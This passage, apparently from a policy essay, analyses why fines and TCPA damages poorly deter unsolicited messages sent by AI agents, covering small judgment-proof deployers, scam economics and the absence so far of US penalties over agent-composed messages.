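Many deployers of AI agents are established companies, such as airlines, banks and shops like the garden centre. They have the same reasons to avoid liability as they would with human staff, and they can prevent many violations more cheaply. The AI Village's operators changed their rules the day after Rob Pike's angry reply, without any threat of a lawsuit. But a fine or dismissal does not deter an AI agent itself. A call-centre worker may hesitate before ringing someone who has refused, for fear of losing the job. A penalty can change an AI agent's behaviour only through what the deployer decides to install, test or forbid, so it will do little about faults that the deployer could not have foreseen.

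Other deployers are honest but too small for large penalties to matter. Suppose a two-person company with $50,000 in assets lets an AI agent text 200,000 people, and 1,000 of the texts are illegal. At $500 per illegal text, it owes $500,000, ten times its assets. The first 100 violations would use up everything it has, so the other 900 cost it nothing extra, and the damages give it no reason to reduce 1,000 violations to 200. In general, a company with assets A that commits n violations at a penalty of F each can lose at most the smaller of n × F and A.

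Bulk-texting software already let companies with little to lose reach many people, once they had written one text and found a list of numbers. But a company that wanted 200,000 individual sales conversations needed dozens of callers, and a company that could pay them usually had something to lose. With AI agents, a small company can hold that many conversations too. For deployers with little to lose, a rule that takes effect before the harm, such as a carrier's limit on new customers, is likely to work better than a penalty afterwards.

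Scammers will use AI agents too. According to Murray and colleagues, people who lost money to telephone scams in the first half of 2025 lost $3,690 on average. A scammer who succeeds on one call in 100,000 therefore earns about 3.7 cents a call, which is too little to pay a human caller but may be enough to pay for software. Penalties are unlikely to deter that scammer unless the government can find them and collect.

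### No penalty yet over an AI agent's message

By early December 2026, no American regulator or court appears to have penalised anyone for an unsolicited message that an AI agent composed and sent. In *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, Nair (2026) counted 13 actions since the FTC began a campaign against deceptive AI claims in September 2024, all concerning companies' marketing claims. The article comes from a machine-written news site, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain, but the case against Air AI fits the pattern. Nair also reports that a draft bill from June 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would set up a registration system and make the FTC the main authority for consumer-focused AI agents. Congress has not enacted it.

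None of the closest cases involves an AI system that both chose its message and started the contact. The calls that imitated President Biden used an AI-generated voice, but Steve Kramer, the consultant behind them, chose the message. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. In the British cases about avatar software, a person selected each recorded line. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer, but the customer had started that conversation.

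Such cases may be hard to recognise. A complaint about missing opt-out links does not need to mention who or what wrote the emails, and recipients often cannot tell. Some companies may also have settled private claims without publicity.

Deployers could still face penalties, although none has so far. DISH paid the government eleven years after the lawsuit began, and AI agents have been sending messages in large numbers for only a year or two. Recipients generally have four years to sue under the TCPA, so a text that an AI agent sends this month could lead to a lawsuit as late as December 2030.
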